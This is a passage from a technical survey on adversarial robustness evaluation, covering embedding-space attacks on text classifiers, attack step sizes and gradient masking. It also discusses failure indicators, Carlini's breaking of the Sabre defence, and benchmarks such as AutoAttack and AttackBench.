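Zhu and colleagues made such a comparison with RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT. They fine-tuned it in three ways: without adversarial training, with standard PGD adversarial training, and with FreeLB, which also learns from the intermediate PGD steps. They then ran 2,000 steps of PGD to find the largest increase in loss around each text. In a check with $\epsilon = 0.01\|X\|_2$, PGD reached almost the same value from 100 random starts, which is good evidence that the search worked at that budget.

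Each text had its own budget, which they reduced until a FreeLB-trained reference model withstood the attack. This favours FreeLB, but using a PGD-trained reference gave similar results. The datasets test whether one sentence implies another (RTE), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC). The first two columns of numbers are medians over texts that all the models classified correctly, and the last is a rough calculation from them:

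| Dataset | Training | Loss before attack | Largest increase | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary | 0.00045 | 0.00051 | 0.76 |
| RTE | PGD | 0.00062 | 0.00047 | 0.56 |
| RTE | FreeLB | 0.00041 | 0.00030 | 0.55 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 0.00052 | 0.00061 | 0.78 |
| CoLA | PGD | 0.04361 | 0.01282 | 0.26 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 0.00072 | 0.00014 | 0.18 |
| MRPC | Ordinary | 0.0019 | 0.0102 | 1.85 |
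| MRPC | PGD | 0.0054 | 0.0057 | 0.72 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 0.0027 | 0.0036 | 0.85 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the increases in loss that FreeLB gives the most robust model. On CoLA, the PGD-trained model's loss increased 21 times as much as the ordinary model's. But the PGD-trained model was also less confident to begin with, giving the right answer a probability of about 95.7% instead of 99.95%, and the same shift in a model's scores raises the loss far more when its confidence is lower. Log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class) correct for this. Measured in log-odds, the PGD-trained model was much less sensitive than the ordinary one, and FreeLB no longer leads clearly on RTE or MRPC.

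These figures measure how fast the output changes as the embeddings move away from a text, which is local sensitivity rather than robust accuracy. Miyato and colleagues say their training isn't meant as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. They wanted better ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training cut the error on IMDB from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random noise on the same labelled reviews cut it only to 7.20%.

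### Mapping the embeddings back to tokens

An attacker who can only submit text has to turn the perturbed vectors into tokens. The simplest method is to choose the nearest embedding in the vocabulary for each one, as in the attack on TabNet. *TextBugger* (2018) uses FGSM with this step as a baseline.

Here too, steps that are too small change nothing. BERT-tiny's smallest distance between tokens is 0.030, so an $L_\infty$ budget below half of that would return every text unchanged, provided the mapping measures distance in the same norm. With a large budget, every token may move far enough to be replaced, which produces what *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) calls "word-salad outputs".

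A toy example shows why the nearest token is often a poor choice. The embeddings are (2, 0) for "good", (1.5, 1) for "fine" and (−2, 0) for "bad", and the score for a positive review is the first coordinate. The loss rises by 1 for each unit the score falls, so its gradient is (−1, 0). An $L_2$ step of 0.4 moves "good" to (1.6, 0). The nearest token is still "good", so the text doesn't change.

Gradient-guided substitution skips the perturbed vector and estimates the effect of each possible swap, as TabPGD does for categories. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ changes the loss by roughly

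$$g_i \cdot (e_b - e_a),$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are their embeddings. In the example this is 0.5 for "fine" and 4 for "bad". Multiplying the embeddings by $c$ divides the gradient by $c$, so the estimate doesn't change and the rescaling problem disappears. But the best swap by this measure is "bad", which reverses the meaning of the review. The attack therefore needs a separate rule about which words may replace which. The attack on toxicity classifiers in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) uses embedding gradients to guide the choice among substitutes proposed by a language model.

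Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, compared both approaches on sentiment classifiers. FGSM-style attacks with nearest-neighbour mapping could fool the classifiers, but they produced sentences that scored badly for fluency. HotFlip, which uses the substitution estimate, did much better. On film-review sentences averaging 22 words, changing a single word with HotFlip cut accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%. On two sets of longer restaurant reviews, changing one word lowered accuracy by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Length may be one reason for the difference, but Xu and colleagues also point out that the film classifier had far less training data and that film reviews express sentiment less directly.

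Other methods keep the gradient search closer to real text. *SemAttack* (2022) maps the perturbed input back to tokens after each iteration, so it computes the next gradient on an actual sentence. Barham and Feizi keep only the largest word changes and point each one towards a single nearby word. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds a text, from 122.53 for Miyato and colleagues' perturbations to 119.02. The original reviews had a perplexity of 117.93. The changes may not reach the words they point towards, so the result still has to be mapped to tokens.

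A third approach relaxes the choice of token by giving each position a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The network receives the weighted average of the embeddings, such as 70% "good" and 30% "fine". The attack adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent, then draws real tokens from them. Rescaling the embeddings does not change what the probabilities mean. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) reports that this approach cut a classifier's accuracy on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, from 94.2% to 2.5%. BERT-Attack, which substitutes words without using gradients, had reduced it to 10.6%.

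Attacks often succeed less when they have to end in real tokens, because they may depend on many small changes at once. If 20 tokens each lower the score by 0.05, together they lower it by 1, but mapping each changed embedding to its nearest token may restore all 20 original tokens. Requiring the new text to resemble the old one lowers success further, as *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) found when it put more weight on similarity. The problem also affects attacks on reasoning models. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), mapping an optimised embedding to its nearest tokens typically returned the attack's loss to its starting level.

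Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, avoid the lookup by training a decoder to write text from a perturbed vector. They encode an AG News article, apply FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and decode the result. The success rate was 15% for world news and 33% for science and technology. But the decoder changes the articles even without an attack. It turned a report on Olympic cyclists in Athens into one about Indian and Australian cricket, which shares little with the original beyond its topic label. The success rates therefore reflect how the classifier behaves on newly written articles more than its robustness to small changes in the originals.

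### A valid text attack asks a different question

Xu and colleagues require an adversarial text to fool the classifier, resemble the original, read naturally and keep its true label. For an image, a small perturbation norm usually ensures the last three. For text, Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, note that a limit in embedding space doesn't guarantee an imperceptible change to the words, and they count edits instead. Recent attack papers such as *LBA* (2026) report the share of words changed, along with semantic similarity, grammatical errors and perplexity. Automatic checks like these can fail too. When Xu and colleagues tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, it rated word salad highly.

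Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding attacker as "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can reach embeddings that no text produces. That holds only if the perturbation budget is large enough to include the edits. If an edit swaps $k$ words and moves their embeddings by $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the budget for the whole sequence must be at least $\sqrt{r_1^2 + \dots + r_k^2}$. In Miyato and colleagues' normalised space, two random words are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 256} \approx 22.6$ apart, so a budget of 5 includes only swaps between unusually close neighbours.

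A model's prediction can stay the same under any small change to the embeddings but still change when a word is replaced. Zhang and colleagues calculated bounds on BERT-tiny's output for 100 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. For 95 of them, the bounds ruled out any change of prediction when every embedding coordinate could move by up to 0.002. For the full network, the bounds rest partly on a sampled error estimate with a safety margin. No other token's embedding lies within 0.030 of the original, so this result doesn't cover any one-word substitutions.

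A weak text attack can also make language models look safer than image models. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested an image classifier with FGSM and PGD, which sharply reduced its accuracy. It tested a DistilBERT spam filter with a predefined set of text changes, which had little effect on the filter's confidence. Only the image attacks searched for the model's weaknesses, so the results are weak evidence that language models are more robust than image models.

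### Does a larger embedding make a classifier more vulnerable?

In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) trained recurrent classifiers with embeddings of 100 to 1,100 dimensions. They attacked each classifier with a word-substitution method that uses only the model's output scores, then tested all the classifiers on the altered texts. On IMDB, accuracy was 22% to 33% when a classifier had the same embedding dimension as the attacked one, and 68% to 86% when it did not. They conclude that adversarial texts are tuned to a particular dimension.

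The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the model with the matching dimension was always the one the attack was designed for. Attacks often work less well on other models. Testing the attack on a second model with the same dimension but separately trained embeddings and weights would show whether dimension matters.

Their figures for attacks on each model directly are more useful for that question:

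| Dimension | IMDB, before | IMDB, after | Twitter, before | Twitter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 26% | 78.6% | 56.4% |
| 300 | 91% | 29% | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| 500 | 91% | 27% | 80.8% | 63.0% |
| 900 | 94% | 24% | 80.8% | 63.8% |
| 1,100 | 93% | 28% | 79.8% | 65.4% |

On Twitter messages, the accuracy lost to word substitutions shrinks steadily as the embeddings grow, from 22.2 percentage points at 100 dimensions to 14.4 at 1,100. On IMDB there is no clear trend. Larger embeddings therefore didn't make these classifiers consistently more vulnerable.

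For PGD on embeddings, the answer also depends on the norm. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured how far their substitutions moved the embeddings of IMDB reviews. As the embedding dimension increased from 200 to 1,100, the median $L_1$ distance rose from 178 to 388, the $L_2$ distance stayed close to 15, and the $L_\infty$ distance fell from 3.4 to 2.1. An $L_\infty$ budget of 2.5 would therefore include most of the substitutions at 1,100 dimensions but few of those at 200. On Twitter, the median $L_2$ distance rose by about half over the same range, so a fixed $L_2$ budget isn't equivalent across dimensions either.

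## How can one tell whether an attack was run strongly enough?

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. How close it comes depends on how well the attack searches the perturbations that the budget allows, which is determined by settings such as the step size, the number of steps, the restarts and the loss.

When two attacks are run with the same budget, the lower robust accuracy is closer to the truth, provided that the attack's examples obey the limits. Two libraries gave 79.4% and 83.8% for the same network on the particle-accelerator data solely because their searches differed. Combining attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, because a row counts as robust only if it survives all of them. If one attack breaks 20 of 100 rows and another breaks 16, including 6 that the first missed, robust accuracy is at most 74%.

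### Can the steps cross the box?

The quickest check is to multiply the number of steps by the step size. An attack with $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ can move a feature by at most $T\alpha$, so it needs $T\alpha \ge \epsilon$ to reach the edge of an $L_\infty$ box from the original input. A random start can put a feature's perturbation at $-\epsilon$ when the best value is $+\epsilon$, so reaching every corner from any start requires $T\alpha \ge 2\epsilon$.

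A linear model shows what happens when the steps fall short. Its gradient signs never change, so each feature moves straight towards its best edge and stops there. Let the steps total $c\epsilon$, with $c$ between 0 and 2, and let the random start be uniform. On average, each feature then ends at this share of the displacement that FGSM gives it:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{c}{2}\right)^2.$$

| Steps total | Average share of FGSM's displacement |
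|---|---|
| $0.5\epsilon$ | 44% |
| $\epsilon$ | 75% |
| $1.5\epsilon$ | 94% |
| $2\epsilon$ | 100% |

If the step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, PGD with a random start uses on average only 75% of its budget against a linear model. With a budget of 0.4, it then does about as much damage as FGSM with 0.3. BIM doesn't have this problem because it starts from the original input, so steps totalling $\epsilon$ are enough to use the full budget.

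Restarts make up for short steps only in tables with few features. The best of 20 random starts reaches about 93% of FGSM's effect with 10 equally weighted features, but about 81% with 100, because starting values that help the attack and those that hinder it largely cancel out across many features.

He and colleagues used this schedule in TabAttackBench, with ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ for both BIM and PGD. They show success rates only as curves, and describe those of FGSM, BIM and PGD as nearly identical on several datasets. The budgets at which the curves level off give an indirect way to check whether PGD trails FGSM. On logistic regression, where a complete PGD attack would match FGSM, PGD levelled off at a larger budget on 3 of the 11 datasets:

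| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wine quality | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

On the other eight datasets, all three attacks levelled off at the same budget. This is consistent with the calculation that PGD should need about a third more budget than FGSM, because the tested budgets are too far apart to show many differences of that size. PGD therefore probably trails FGSM on these linear models.

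The random start may also explain another result from He et al., who found that PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns, while FGSM and BIM changed almost none when attacking neural networks. They attribute this to PGD's projection. But a random start shifts every column up or down, and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 cancels the roughly half of these shifts that point out of range. PGD may have changed the remaining columns without its gradient steps contributing.

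### A training attack that used a third of its budget

A nominal budget can also be misleading about adversarial training. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) studied whether a classifier can be robust and also treat men and women alike. They used the 45,222 complete records in the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. The attack could change six standardised numerical columns, such as age and working hours, but not the 96 one-hot columns.

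Rivas and Frank's training attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the original row, inside a nominal radius of 0.3, so no feature could move by more than 0.10. They state this limit and describe the attack as a fixed source of stress during training, not as a solution to the maximisation at 0.3. The limit matters when comparing their models with others "trained at 0.3".

The final evaluation used a different schedule of ten steps of $2\epsilon/10$ from one random start, for a total of exactly $2\epsilon$. On an ordinary logistic regression, PGD then matched FGSM to the last printed digit at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, as the arithmetic implies. Because the model is linear, no other attack within the same limits can do more damage.

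Evaluating with the training schedule would have badly overstated robustness. On that logistic regression, ten steps of 0.01 have the same effect as FGSM with a budget of 0.1. At a nominal budget of 0.3, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) would have come out at about 73.1% instead of the correct 64.1%.

The results below are averages over three random seeds, with an evaluation budget of 0.3. The gap is the share of men the model predicts to be high earners minus the share of women, in percentage points.

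| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, attack | Attack success rate | Gap, no attack | Gap, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.45% | 64.12% | 14.33% | 18.95 | 23.85 |
| Logistic regression, PGD | 74.02% | 71.88% | 2.37% | 18.48 | 19.18 |
| Logistic regression, PGD with fairness limit | 69.14% | 67.30% | 1.94% | 9.13 | 9.17 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 78.27% | 62.75% | 18.64% | 18.64 | 24.22 |
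| Neural network, PGD | 77.53% | 74.20% | 3.30% | 18.30 | 18.89 |
| Neural network, PGD with fairness limit | 74.32% | 71.09% | 3.03% | 10.04 | 9.59 |

PGD training prevented most of the damage even though it could move inputs only a short distance. It also stopped the attack from widening the gap between men and women by much, but it barely changed the gap that existed before the attack.

To narrow that gap, Rivas and Frank limited the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities during training. A limit of 0.015, used in the table, roughly halved the gap under attack and lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 points for the logistic regression and 3.1 for the neural network. Tightening the limit from 0.025 to 0.005 cut the logistic regression's gap under attack from 15.37 points to 0.25, but its balanced accuracy fell from 70.67% to 58.98%. For the neural network,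 the gap fell from 14.81 points to 2.91 and balanced accuracy from 73.07% to 66.95%.

The tighter limit also reversed another inequality. With the loosest limit, the logistic regression under attack recognised a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, by 9.76 percentage points. With the tightest limit, the women's share was larger by 19.87 points. Rivas and Frank prove that the lead passes from men to women exactly when the women's rate rises, relative to the men's, by more than the men's original lead. After PGD training, for example, men led by 17.32 points without an attack. An attack with a limit of 0.015 shifted the gap by 20.30 points, which left women about 3 points ahead. Most of that shift came from recognising fewer men. The exact limit at which the lead changes is uncertain, because near that point the results varied between seeds by more than the size of the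 lead.

The evaluation is less conclusive for the neural networks. Rivas and Frank report a comparison of PGD and FGSM only for the ordinarily trained network, where the success rates were almost the same, 18.64% and 18.58%. On the PGD-trained network, the attack succeeded 3.30% of the time, but it used a single start, and its steps combined were only just long enough to cross the box in a straight line. They may be too short if the best path bends.

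### Step size, iterations and restarts

Steps can also be too long. In the earlier toy example, the score of the true class at a distance $t$ from the input was $0.3 - 16t + 160t^2$. With a step of 0.1, the attack moves from 0 to 0.1, where the slope has changed sign, so the next step takes it back to 0. However many iterations it runs, it alternates between these two points, which both have a score of 0.3, and misses the adversarial example halfway between them.

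He et al. seem to have run into this problem with BIM on a transformer for tables. As the budget grew, the success rate fell from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE and from about 35% to almost zero on a breast-cancer dataset. Reducing the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the iterations to 20 removed the drop. The quoted default step size of 0.2 conflicts with the $\epsilon/10$ in their description of the set-up, so it isn't clear which setting produced the original curves. An evaluator can also prevent such drops by keeping every adversarial example found at a smaller budget.

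The practical test is to double the number of iterations and see whether robust accuracy falls, since no single number is enough in every case. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) mentions two published defences that were evaluated with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD and later proved much weaker than reported.

Restarts help when success depends on where the search begins. If a random start has a 30% chance of leading to an adversarial example, ten starts have a 97% chance of finding at least one. At 0.1% per start, the chance is only 1%, and improving the gradients or the loss is a better use of the computation. The evaluator should count a row as robust only if every restart fails, because averaging robust accuracy over restarts would measure robustness against an attacker who tries only once.

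### The loss and the stopping rule

Cross-entropy can stop giving useful gradients when a model is very confident. Multiplying the weights and bias of the logistic regression from the first section by 100 leaves all its decisions unchanged but raises the example's score from 0.45 to 45. The gradient contains the factor $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. In single precision, $p$ rounds to exactly 1, so a program that computes $p - 1$ directly gets zero. FGSM then doesn't move the input at any budget, although a change of 0.13 per feature still flips the label.

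A loss based on the raw class scores, called logits, avoids this:

$$f_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x).$$

The attack minimises this margin and succeeds once it falls below zero, because the model then no longer predicts the true class $y$. The margin's gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident.

With more than two classes, a misclassified point can have a lower cross-entropy loss than a correctly classified one. If the true class has a probability of 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the prediction is correct and the loss is 0.92. If the true class has 0.45 and another has 0.50, the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that keeps the point with the highest cross-entropy can therefore discard a success. It should keep any misclassified point it finds and use the loss to choose only among correctly classified points.

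Stopping an attack at the first misclassification saves time without changing robust accuracy, provided that each row stops separately. For tabular data, the program should round the row and correct any values that break the table's rules before checking the prediction. Otherwise it may stop just past the decision boundary, where rounding restores the original label, and miss an example a few steps further on that would stay misclassified after rounding.

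### Gradient masking

An attack with reasonable settings can still miss adversarial examples that exist because the model's gradients don't lead to them. This is called gradient masking. Rounding inside the model can make gradients zero, randomness can make them unreliable, and a faulty component can make them point the wrong way.

FGSM beating PGD is one sign that PGD was run too weakly, since PGD can reach every point that FGSM can if its steps are long enough. The first check should therefore be whether the step size times the number of steps at least equals the perturbation budget. In the time-series comparison above, one-step FGSM beat the ten-step version on the recurrent network. The steps may have been too short, or the search may have failed for another reason.

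A gradient attack is also suspect if random noise of the same size does more damage. Noise uses no information about the model, so a working gradient attack should easily beat it. A gradient-free search that beats PGD, as happened with the forecaster TimeMoE, points to the same problem.

A more direct test is to run the attack with an unlimited budget. If every feature can take any value in its range, the attack can turn any row into one that the model assigns to another class. Robust accuracy should then fall to zero, unless the model always predicts the same class. On a min-max-scaled table, an $L_\infty$ budget of 1 is large enough for this test.

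On tables, this test has to be run without the mask, because a model can legitimately keep its prediction if the fields that decide it are fixed. With 96 of 102 columns fixed, as in the Adult experiment, some accuracy might survive any change to the other six. The grey-picture argument for a budget of 0.5 also needs care when classes are unbalanced. At that budget, an attacker can move every row to the same midpoint, so accuracy can't exceed the share of the largest class. That limit is about 10% for ten equally common digits, but 99% for payments of which 1% are fraudulent.

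### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned warning signs like these into six automatic checks:

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients: part of the model has no usable derivative | The gradient is zero or the program returns an error | Substitute a usable derivative for that part |
| Stochastic gradients: randomness or noisy training makes them uninformative | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, over 100 random points within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over the randomness |
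| Implementation error: the attack returns its last point | The model misclassifies an earlier point but not the last one | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the improvement in the best loss | Increase the step size or the iterations |
| Non-adaptive attack: it targets a stand-in that leaves out part of the system | The example fools the stand-in but not the real system | Attack the whole system |
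| Unreachable misclassification: the search gets stuck, for instance in a flat region | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The usual remedy for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the troublesome component normally to get the prediction, but treats it as returning its input unchanged when computing the gradient. For instance, a component that rounds 8.4 accounts to 8 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. With BPDA the gradient passes through it, so the attacker at least learns whether to add or remove accounts.

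Pintor and colleagues found an implementation error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. An attack could reach an adversarial example, move on to a correctly classified point and be recorded as a failure. Wrapping the attack in a function that stores the best point found fixes this without changing the library.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* recommends checking a few inputs for shattered and stochastic gradients before starting the full attack. Afterwards, the evaluator checks whether the attack found an adversarial example but failed to return it, stopped before the optimisation had converged, or succeeded against the surrogate model but not the target. The evaluator then fixes any problem and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails without any of these signs, the last check is to run it with an unlimited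 perturbation budget.

The checks come from work on images, audio and malware, and some need adapting to tables. The test for shattered gradients measures the whole gradient, so it misses one rounded column among twenty ordinary ones, which checking each column separately would find. The radius of 0.001 suits features scaled from 0 to 1, but on unscaled incomes it would test changes of a tenth of a cent. The convergence test needs well over ten steps, because in a ten-step attack the last ten steps account for all the improvement.

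Reusing adversarial examples made for another model can also create a mismatch between the stand-in and the real system. Rivas and Frank trained a neural network on the original data plus ten adversarial copies, all made against a fixed older network. The new network's balanced accuracy was 78.61% without an attack. Fresh attacks on it with a budget of 0.3 reduced that to 4.45%, far below the ordinary network's 62.75%. Testing with stored examples from the old network could easily have missed this weakness.

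Even if none of the six signs appears, a stronger attack may still succeed. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Sabre: four broken versions

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, by Carlini (2024), shows that a faulty gradient can make an evaluation completely misleading. Its example is Sabre, a defence that processes an input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Sabre's designers reported that the best attacks succeeded on 11% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, compared with 29% for the previous best defence.

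Several of the published results should have raised suspicion. Accuracy was 92.66% at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image into the same grey square. On a speech dataset, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack but 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. PGD with 100 iterations also reduced accuracy less than FGSM did, and there was no test with random noise.

The cause was an unnecessary use of BPDA, which replaced the useful gradient of Sabre's processing step with a much poorer approximation. After Carlini changed the one line of code responsible, accuracy on the digit dataset MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, fell below 5% with the original 7 iterations and to zero with 100. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the wrong gradient, and only the last few percentage points came from too few iterations.

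Sabre's designers then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each with another small change:

| Version | Problem with the gradient | Change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a useful gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | A "differentiable" rounding function had a negative slope almost everywhere | Add BPDA | Attack success of 21% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10 |
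| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while computing the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% accuracy |

BPDA caused the failure in the original version but fixed it in the second, so it isn't safe to apply by default and should be used only where the real derivative is missing or wrong. The version that gave the 21% on MNIST turned every pixel black or white. Earlier work had found an attack success rate of only 13% for this conversion alone, so the rest of Sabre seems to have made the model weaker. The CIFAR-10 result for the second version comes from a network that Carlini trained with the published code, because the designers hadn't yet released their own trained network.

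Not all of the six indicators would have caught these faults. The third version's zero gradient is easy to detect, but in the second and fourth versions the gradient was not zero and may not have been noisy. If every step makes the attack worse, the best loss never improves and the attack passes the convergence test. An attack with an unlimited budget would be much more likely to expose the problem, because it should succeed but would fail.

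### What the path of an attack can reveal

Recording the intermediate points that PGD produces can help show whether the search worked. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded them for three small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had PGD training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

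The accuracy tests used 20 steps of $0.25\epsilon$, which total $5\epsilon$, from each of three random starts. An image counted as robust only if the attack failed from all three.

| Training | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The network trained with a budget of 0.1 lost nearly all its accuracy when the test budget doubled. The Adult models were trained with changes of at most 0.10 but kept most of their accuracy at a test budget of 0.3. How well robustness carries over to larger budgets therefore depends heavily on the data and on which features can change.

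Durgule recorded one attack path for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two PGD-trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. One would expect this, because the attacks used a perturbation budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies differed by only 2.3 percentage points. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish robust models from weak ones, but bases this on a 60-point difference in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

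The comparison of gradient directions is more convincing. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The networks were about equally robust at that budget, so a steady gradient is not a measure of robustness, but it does help in choosing the attack's settings. When the direction hardly changes, FGSM may already be close to the best attack, whereas a low similarity suggests trying more, smaller steps.

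The number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks most clearly. This is partly by definition, because an image counts as robust for a given start if it lasts all 20 steps. If many images fail only in the last few steps, a longer attack would probably break more. Here, the loss curves had levelled off before step 20, which suggests that more steps from the same starting points would have changed little.

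## Which standard evaluation protocols exist, and does the choice change the result?

Two careful evaluators can choose different step sizes, losses and numbers of restarts, and get different scores for the same model. Standard protocols fix some of these choices. The general ones come from image classification, and two newer ones were built for tabular data.

### A checklist and its limits

The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Carlini and colleagues last updated in February 2019, sorts its advice by how much damage a mistake can do. An evaluation can fail completely if it has no precise threat model, if the attack doesn't have access to the whole defence, or if nobody can download the trained model and code. Less serious mistakes include omitting a gradient-free attack, an attack that uses only the predicted label, or examples transferred from a similar model. For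 some defences, Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations of each input.

FGSM should never be the only attack in an evaluation, because a model can resist it just by masking its gradients. Running both BIM and PGD adds little, since they differ mainly in the random start, so testing with FGSM, BIM and PGD is less thorough than testing with three distinct attacks. A model trained on one attack also needs testing with a different one.

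The checklist doesn't specify an attack, a dataset or a budget, so two groups can follow all of it and still get scores that aren't comparable. Carlini and colleagues also warn against following it blindly, because a useless defence could meet every item, while some of the strongest defences of the time, including the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, didn't meet them all.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

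AutoAttack replaces most of that judgement with a program. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks and fixed all their settings, so the evaluator supplies only the model, the data, the norm and epsilon:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with automatic step sizes and cross-entropy loss, run once for 100 iterations.
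- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The adaptive steps and momentum in the tabular attack CAPGD come from APGD. APGD also returns to the best point found so far whenever it halves the step size.

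The new loss, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), deals with the vanishing gradients of very confident models. It divides the negative of the margin by the gap between the largest logit, $f_{(1)}$, and the third largest, $f_{(3)}$:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \ne y} f_k(x) - f_y(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}.$$

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is $(3-5)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the loss at $-0.5$, but the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero.

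In Croce and Hein's comparison of PGD variants on 43 image models, the choice of loss changed robust accuracy more than the choice of step-size rule. With the best fixed-step version, average robust accuracy was 54.84% using cross-entropy and 50.47% using DLR. Automatic step sizes lowered these figures to 54.00% and 48.53%.

The choice of attack can change how models rank. The list that accompanies the *AutoAttack* code (Croce and Hein, 2020) has 44 CIFAR-10 models, evaluated under an $L_\infty$ budget of about 8/255. The model whose designers had reported the highest robust accuracy, 71.22%, scored 1.35% under AutoAttack and came 42nd. The model with the next highest reported accuracy, 68.7%, scored 36.45% and came 37th. The model that came first scored 65.88%, close to its reported 65.87%. Some reported figures come from a subset of the test images or from another trained copy of the model,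 but that can hardly explain a fall of almost 70 points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image models, adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation in October 2020. It also fixes the datasets and budgets, so models on the same leaderboard have faced the same attacks under the same limits. It offers the models for download and excludes defences that merely stop gradient attacks from working.

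Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test. A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a defence devised after the set was chosen. Some of the attacks may also be unnecessary. In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues removed AutoAttack's components one at a time on four robust models and found that shorter sequences often did about as well with much less computation.

### AttackBench: the same attack in different libraries

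*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranks attacks instead of models. It compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, with forward and backward passes counted separately, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

They scored each attack against the best result that any of the attacks had found for each image. Let $A$ be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against the budget, $\rho$ the accuracy without an attack, and $\epsilon_0$ the smallest budget at which the attacks together break every image. The score is

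$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}.$$

Suppose a model classifies three inputs correctly, and the smallest known successful changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Then $\epsilon_0 = 0.3$, and the best area is the average of the three, 0.2. An attack that needs changes of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4 has an area of 0.217, because the 0.4 is capped at $\epsilon_0$. Its score is $(0.3 - 0.217)/(0.3 - 0.2)$, or about 83%.

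Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models, some of the $L_\infty$ scores were:

| Attack | Library | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | Original code | 97.6% |
| APGD | Original code | 97.5% |
| BIM | Foolbox | 94.6% |
| APGD | ART | 77.5% |
| FGSM | Five libraries | 62.9% |

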